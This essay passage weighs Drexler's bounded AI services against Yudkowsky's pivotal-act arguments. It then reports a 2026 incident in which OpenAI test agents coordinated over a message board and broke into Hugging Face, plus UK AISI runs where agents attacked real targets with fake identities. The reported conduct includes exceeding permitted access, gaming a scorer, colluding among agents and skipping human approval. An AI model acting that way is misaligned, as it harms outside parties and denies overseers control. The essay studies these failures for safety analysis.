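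Governments can change this calculation by making companies insure against the full damage, or by requiring a person to approve large contracts, moves into new businesses and changes to an AI system's goals. Every firm under the law would then bear a similar cost, so a careful company would be less likely to lose customers to a reckless one. Firms in countries without such a law would still have an advantage. A person could also satisfy the approval rule by approving everything without reading it, which would provide little protection.

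## Defending against dangerous AI built by others

Even with a law that keeps people in charge of companies, a reckless firm that ignores it or a government outside its reach could build an agent with broad goals and strong capabilities. Some writers accept that safe services could translate books, design bridges and set prices, but they doubt that any safe system could do another useful task, which is to stop everyone else from building a dangerous agent.

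### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in September 2021, in an online debate with Ngo about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. He expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Somebody would therefore have to use an early AGI to prevent this, a feat he calls a *pivotal act*. He argued that if people could do a pivotal act without superintelligent AI, they could do it straight away, and he knew of no such act.

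His example was to build microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air, and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He wasn't proposing this. It stood in for another act that he thought would be easier to do safely, but which he didn't name because he thought it was also politically unacceptable. Rohin Shah summarised the argument in the *Alignment Newsletter* as implying that the AI system must produce "high-impact, world-rewriting plans".

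Melting every GPU is a broad goal, but the system could stop once the chips were gone, and people could then make more. In comments on Ngo's written case, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that if the world lost ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, along with its suppliers, people would fail to rebuild this capacity within two years but succeed within ten. Yudkowsky found that reasonable. A single act of destruction might therefore delay dangerous AI by only a few years, and preventing it permanently would require continual monitoring. If one AI system had that job and the power to overcome resistance, it would have the dangerous combination, so this task is a more serious test of the possibility claim than maximising a company's profit.

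### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, in which people use AI to make progress on AI safety faster than they could themselves. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous than designing the microscopic machines, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo answered that such a system would be solving intellectual problems, not trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, and that some problems are dangerous to solve because anyone who understands them well can easily see how to do great harm.

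He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. The system will also be able to drive blue cars, because the skills are almost the same. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it excellent at driving red cars without also giving it the skills to drive blue ones. Similarly, a system that could design machines to melt every GPU would have much of what it needed to take over the world, even if nobody had trained it to do so.

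The comparison is about abilities, and a system that can drive a blue car need not want to. Yudkowsky worried that so little would separate the two that training could easily produce the dangerous behaviour by accident. He also said that his model of intelligence rules out very little in principle, and he thought people could build almost any kind of mind safely if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he was talking about what developers would build first, using methods like today's. His argument is therefore mainly an objection to the training claim, and he comes close to granting the possibility claim.

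### Ngo's case for less general systems

Ngo thought developers could build systems that understood the world much better than people do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete for power, whereas developers can train a system to answer questions. He pictured a system trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might interpret the results brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing if left to work for a month, because its training had never required a long memory.

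Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's memory was a sensible precaution but didn't trust it. He recalled a language model that handled passages about ten times as long as those in its training, and said a hundredfold increase wouldn't surprise him. If working time could also increase a hundredfold, a system trained on one-day jobs might keep working for more than three months.

Ngo began his written case with the history of AI. People had expected that playing chess well would require something like general intelligence, but the program that beat the best players was useless for almost anything else. The same was true of Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and the prediction of protein shapes. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AI systems were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of science.

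Yudkowsky accepted that an AI system might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before anyone built one that could destroy the world. He didn't expect an AI system to design microscopic machines before then, and he thought it was no coincidence that only this harder task could lead to a pivotal act. He said that if a machine-checked proof could save the world, he would immediately make that the main direction of research.

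In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how good at science such limited systems could become. Ngo argued that if they could do better research than a person of well below average intelligence, it would be odd for them to get stuck before reaching the level of the best scientists, since all human brains are very similar. Yudkowsky suspected they would get stuck before reaching even the lower of these levels. He also thought it would be "quite weird" if there were a long period when AI systems could hold humanlike conversations and run companies but were still not much good at science.

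The models of 2026 come fairly close to that description, although the businesses they run are small and often badly managed. They also prove theorems while doing poorly at open-ended research, so strength in one ability has come with less strength in others than Yudkowsky expected. But Ngo's examples were specialised programs, and the systems developers now find most useful are general. None of them has done anything as hard as a pivotal act, so the main disagreement remains open.

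### Generating, rating and refining

Some readers of the debate thought a system without goals could still plan a pivotal act, such as melting GPUs. A language model could write thousands of rough plans and rate each for feasibility. It could then break the best ones into steps, and write and rate several versions of each step. Each of these jobs ends within minutes, and none requires the model to have the goal of getting the plan carried out.

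One reply is that this procedure is a powerful search, even if every part of it is harmless. Suppose the model writes 100 versions of each step in a ten-step plan and keeps the best version of each. It rates only 1,000 versions, but if the steps don't affect one another, it has chosen the best of 10²⁰ possible plans. A plan selected this strongly for success might succeed by means that people would never accept. Another reply is that a model trained on existing text would be bad at rating engineering that nobody has tried. Someone would first have to make many discoveries, which brings back the question of whether open-ended research needs a persistent goal.

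Ngo had a similar idea, a planner that works on hypothetical situations and doesn't try to achieve anything in the real one. Yudkowsky thought such a planner might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. He also pointed out that someone could describe the real world to it and connect its output to machines that carry out the plan. Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Drexler's case for tools had convinced him until he read this reply. He imagines asking a perfect text predictor to continue a story about a malevolent superintelligence in our present situation. To do this correctly, the predictor must contain an accurate model of such an agent. He admits that this is less worrying than an agent trying to escape, because the predictor isn't trying to connect that model to anything.

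A plan for a pivotal act is especially hard to carry out safely. Even a harmless planner can produce a dangerous plan, so people normally read a plan before carrying it out. But if Yudkowsky is right that no act within human reach would work, the plan will depend on technology that its readers don't understand. Nobody today could check a design for self-copying machines the way a city engineer can check a flood channel. None of the proposal's steps requires a lasting goal, so it gives some support to the possibility claim, but it doesn't make the act safe.

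### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler would defend against dangerous AI without a single dramatic act. In sections 29 and 32 of his report, he argues that superintelligent services will arrive before AGI agents, or readily could, and that people could use those services to prepare. He accepts that the same services could build AGI agents unless someone prevents it. But an agent that excels at hacking or planning has a decisive advantage only if nobody else has comparable abilities, and these agents would appear in a world that already had excellent strategic advice and security.

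He describes four elements of a defence:

- AI systems compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing protection. The simulations favour the attackers' methods but give the defenders far more resources.
- People put the resulting defences in place before they face a hostile agent.
- Surveillance of physical activity sets an upper limit on what any untrusted group could be capable of.
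- Security services block threats as they appear. Crude ones might have to restrict everyone's resources severely, but Drexler hopes that well-designed ones could be milder.

An AI service can carry out each of these as a series of limited jobs. For example, it could compare one data centre's electricity use with its declared purpose, report the result and stop. The surveillance as a whole would be worldwide and permanent, but institutions run by people could hold the long-term goal, much as a company's directors could while AI services make bounded decisions. This arrangement is safer only if the institutions really stay in control, and worldwide surveillance would give them a great deal of power.

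Drexler also argues against having an AGI agent take control of the world on humanity's behalf. He says people would never agree on the values it should serve or trust it to serve those values, and any attempt to give it control could provoke powerful opponents to strike first. Melting every GPU could provoke the same reaction. But Drexler calls his own proposal an abstract sketch and leaves open how the world would reach the state it describes.

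### The time to prepare

Wei Dai objected that the sketch depends on a period of "unopposed preparation" that Drexler never explains. If anyone can assemble an agent from the services as soon as they exist, the defences and the agent will arrive at nearly the same time.

Suppose the services become good enough to design the defences on date *S*, building the defences takes a time *D*, and someone completes a dangerous agent on date *A*. The defences are ready in time only if

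*A* > *S* + *D*

Drexler argues that advanced AI services can arrive before AGI agents. Wei Dai argued that they have to arrive early enough to build defenses against those agents, which might mean years earlier. His best guess was that Drexler expected AGI agents to need a conceptual breakthrough that services do not. He asked why that breakthrough should come later than all the ones services would need.

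Shah replied that existing systems plan only over limited periods. Like Drexler, he felt that long-term planning was a more fundamental difficulty than the others, but he couldn't say why. He made an exception for intensive reinforcement learning in a very complex environment, which might produce a long-term planner. Two years later, he wrote that a system could prepare a takeover by reading textbooks, in which case there might be no clumsy first attempts to warn defenders.

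Wei Dai's argument is stronger than Drexler's. As of 2026, the same general models work both as services and as agents, so there is no sign of the technical delay on which Drexler's argument depends. Limiting who has the most capable systems could still create a delay. Suppose each group with such a system has an independent 5% risk per year of building a dangerous agent. With 20 such groups, the chance that at least one builds a dangerous agent within two years is 87%. With three groups, it is 26%. The real risks are unknown, but keeping the number of groups small could provide more time to prepare than any feature of how AI develops.

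### Law and diplomacy

Governments could limit access without using advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this approach in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Senior people in AI had suggested to them building a highly persuasive system to convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI. They reply that if good arguments are enough, people can present them now, and that officials in Washington have often been more receptive than they expected. If good arguments aren't enough, the system would have to predict people's reactions and manipulate them, which is a dangerous ability in itself.

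They also consider a worldwide agreement to allow only AI systems that write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. They think this could perhaps work, but that the protection would come from the agreement rather than from the AI. They have found no narrow use of AI that would stop others from building superintelligence, and suspect that this is not a coincidence.

Their point about the agreement also supports Drexler's claim. If governments can stop dangerous projects by law, the task doesn't require an AI system with broad goals and strong capabilities. Inspectors might use AI services to count chips or study satellite pictures, but these are bounded jobs. The strength of the counterexample therefore depends largely on whether Yudkowsky was right in 2021 that people had no way to stop such projects themselves.

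At the time, Yudkowsky thought a ban would require an international effort on the scale of a world war. He thought chemical weapons had been easier to ban because hardly anyone liked them or made much money from them, whereas many countries profit from AI. The United States, he thought, might have to threaten allies with force to make them close chip factories. Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, and noted that the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after agreeing to a ban. But he argued that chips are easier to control than most technologies, because the most advanced ones all depend on a single, complex supply chain. One of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, has more than 100,000 parts. Shulman's argument made Yudkowsky somewhat less pessimistic, though he still worried that other countries would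 eventually copy the supply chain.

Ngo expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He thought convincing examples of AI systems going wrong would make the case for action much stronger. If he is right, a ban becomes more likely as the danger becomes more visible, but it may still come too late.

### Daybreak and the limits of bounded defence

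If a ban fails, people will need defences that work against an agent that already exists. Some AI companies sell part of such a defence. In May 2026, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme that uses its models to find and repair security flaws in software. Business Standard's *OpenAI unveils Daybreak cyber platform to find and fix vulnerabilities* explains that an AI agent studies a customer's code, works out how someone might attack it, and concentrates on the most exposed parts. It can then write a repair, test it and record evidence that the repair worked.

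These are bounded tasks in Drexler's sense. Each repair has an end, even though OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes a continuous loop from listing a customer's systems to proving that each repair worked. The company also says that access and action stay under human control. Anthropic runs a similar programme, Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox. That is good evidence for the possibility claim on this part of defence, and a system that had to wait for people to find the flaws would have been much slower.

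The number of repairs doesn't show how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 300 security flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that is left unrepaired. If defenders repair 95% of the flaws, 15 remain, and the attacker has a 79% chance of finding at least one. If they repair 99%, three remain and the chance falls to 27%. Drexler points out that mathematicians can prove some operating systems secure, so defenders wouldn't have to race attackers to find flaws in the software the proof covers, though an employee could still give away a password.

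Defenders also have to install the repairs, and many hospitals and water companies have few security staff. In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Even with universal access, Daybreak would cover only a small part of what Drexler has in mind. It makes computers harder to break into, but it doesn't reveal who is building a dangerous agent or stop them from training it on their own machines. It also doesn't protect people from persuasion or a new disease.

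Daybreak also illustrates Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars, because finding flaws to repair takes the same skill as finding flaws to exploit. OpenAI acknowledges this and gives customers different levels of access. In August it divided the programme into two tiers, and *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that only the higher one includes the more advanced model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the tiers are called Blue and Red, and that the new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, readily complies with requests for authorised vulnerability research. Checking customers helps keep such a model away from criminals, but it doesn't protect against a model that goes beyond its assignment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into real systems during a security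 test.

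## The security test that led to the Hugging Face break-in

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The agents were taking a test and nobody had given them a broad or lasting goal, so the incident is evidence on whether a limited task limits what a capable system does.

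### What happened in July

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Its instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw, and any other method would supposedly count as failure. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

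To find out how much the models could do, OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking and without the standing instructions and automatic review it uses in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

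OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. On July 8, one agent with an impossible task started leaving messages for others on a shared internal service. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, and one agent sent the others hundreds of assignments. Some got onto the internet and found login details for Hugging Face that users had left exposed. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on the company, running commands on its servers and downloading private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably involved.

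### Answers or the scorer

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI instead describes them as cheating by looking for solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted answers that would let them pass. The agents had little need for an answer key, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer.

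OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they did not need the break-in even to cheat.

The investigators used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Around 60% were mainly motivated by understanding or reaching the scorer, and around 30% by finding solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The tools also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

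The two motives are hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer treated it. OpenAI's shorter account calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions did conflict with the test's purpose, which was to measure skill, but under either motive the agents were trying very hard to pass.

They also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board, over 90% joined the attack. A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the plan manipulative. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered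 alerting a person, and none did.

### How far the bounded-task argument reaches

The bounded-task argument has an exception for anything that helps before the task ends, and it covers most of what the agents did. Internet access, stolen login details and help from other agents could improve an agent's chance of passing within a few days. The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test's target programs. This suggests that it valued the access only as a means of passing the test.

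Drexler could also reply that OpenAI's test didn't meet his conditions, because it scored the agents only on getting the flag, with no penalty for side effects. The agents had a deadline and a budget, but only an instruction limited their methods. This made them a little like Minsky's chess player, which has a narrow aim and unlimited means.

The exception doesn't cover all of the agents' behavior. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. Others left behind programs that would report on the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running. One agent noted that it would never see the information itself and called the act altruistic. An agent concerned only with its own score, before its own deadline, would have no reason to do either of these things. Many of the volunteers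 thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, but volunteering still didn't benefit them.

The message board also acted as a shared memory, which made many separate tasks resemble one long project. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain control of the internal service. No agent had to keep a goal throughout, because later agents could continue the work using what earlier ones had left behind.

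Drexler expected deceptive collusion among AI systems to require peculiar and fragile conditions. The conditions in July were peculiar, since thousands of agents were working at once and many of their tasks were impossible. But the cooperation wasn't very fragile, because OpenAI erased a message board on July 6 and agents built new ones two days later. Drexler's advice to use several different systems might have made cooperation harder, since nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model.

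### Harm without a will

In section 19.7 of his report, Drexler says that tendencies of this kind can arise without anything like a will. An agent might collect login details because training strengthened whatever led to high scores, not because it wanted power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously finding out what it could do, which fits Drexler's view.

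The difference mattered little to Hugging Face during the attack, because it had to shut them out and replace the stolen login details regardless of why the agents had broken in. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The data's privacy was lost either way, but his belief may affect how the two companies settle the matter.

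The difference matters more for protecting the next company at risk. If an agent attacks others only because it can't complete its task, developers can greatly reduce the risk by removing impossible tasks and ending runs that go wrong. If it has an aim of its own, developers would have to look for that aim even if the agent had no record of misbehavior.

### Tests in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* says its staff had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI adds that the agents' instructions identified these networks and listed several systems as off limits. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

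In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

These rates are rough, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

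Willison considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they applied to all the runs, and most agents stayed within the task. Faulty instructions are also only part of the explanation. In some runs they led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed to succeed within the rules and broke them anyway. AISI doesn't yet know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people rather than characters in a test.

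AISI later ran an experiment entirely in simulation and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models did. These attacks corrupt software that other people rely on.

OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its own tests. This can be true even if Astra attacked more often in one kind of test. But outside testers also reported serious misbehaviour. The security company Socket summarises their results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which describes Astra creating fake identities in simulations. Astra also sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a person's approval. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that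 the model is reliable in other settings.

### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that people set the tasks badly. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some may just be very hard, but the figures strongly suggest that agents looked for help when they were stuck. This doesn't explain why the agents cheated instead of reporting failure.

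Another explanation is that training had rewarded this kind of cheating. OpenAI found several examples in its training records. One agent, told to recreate software without seeing the original, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to make a post on a practice social network show a particular time, although the site had no setting for this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often.

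Shah had expected training to discourage break-outs because the first attempts would fail. But OpenAI's records show that one agent failed to reach the internet on May 8 and that others had succeeded by May 26, partly by using information from an earlier message board. In other tasks, agents were rewarded as soon as an attempt to get around the rules worked.

Training may also explain the sacrifices. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams using an official tool, and it believes they extended this habit to channels nobody had approved. An agent with a strong habit of helping other agents might help them even when it gained nothing. But OpenAI's evidence is a pattern over time, and the model was also becoming more capable during training, which could explain the same pattern. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

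The most worrying explanation is that the agents had goals that outlast a task. Their efforts to help others after their own runs had ended are some evidence of this, but nearly all of those efforts concerned the same test, which is evidence against it. The agents often tried to get around automatic checks, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the post suggested that the system might simply be trying very hard to complete its task, in which case communication and concealment are useful steps. That explains most of the attack, but not why some agents gave up their own chances of success.

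The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs, and whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances. The following experiments would help distinguish between the three explanations.

| Experiment | Badly set tasks | Rewarded cheating | Goals that outlast the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only solvable tasks with clear limits | Cheating nearly stops | Cheating continues where it is easier | Cheating continues where it serves the goal |
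| Retrain a copy of the model without the rewarded cheating | Little change | Cheating falls sharply | Could go either way |
| Tell agents midway that they have passed | They stop | They stop | They continue |
| Offer access that is useless for the current task | They ignore it | They mostly ignore it | They take it |

The last two experiments are the most useful for detecting a lasting goal, if the agents don't recognise them as tests. The explanations are also compatible. Impossible tasks may have prompted the agents to look for another way, and training may have taught them which ways tend to work.

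### A failure of training

An agent with an impossible task should say that it can't complete it and stop, which requires no broad or lasting goal. Finding a flaw in one program doesn't require such a goal either, and at least one model has produced a correct answer to each of the 700 other tasks. The incident therefore isn't evidence against the possibility claim, because it gives no reason to think that the work requires the dangerous combination of broad goals and strong capabilities.

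The incident is much stronger evidence against the training claim. OpenAI wanted agents that would do a limited task within its rules, but its methods produced agents that knowingly broke them. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's time-horizon tests was a milder example of the same failure. But nobody has shown that training produced the dangerous combination of broad goals and strong capabilities. The agents could plan, cooperate and overcome resistance, but their shared goal was to pass a test. The incident shows that a system with a narrow goal can do serious harm if only an instruction limits how it pursues that goal.

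There is also some evidence that reducing this risk could make agents less useful. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Long projects need persistence, so training agents to give up sooner would make them worse at those projects. OpenAI has proposed other remedies, including closer monitoring and stronger barriers around its tests.

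In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That may not be enough when many agents work at once. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten. In July, a single agent found the exposed login details and posted them on the message board, where hundreds of others could use them.
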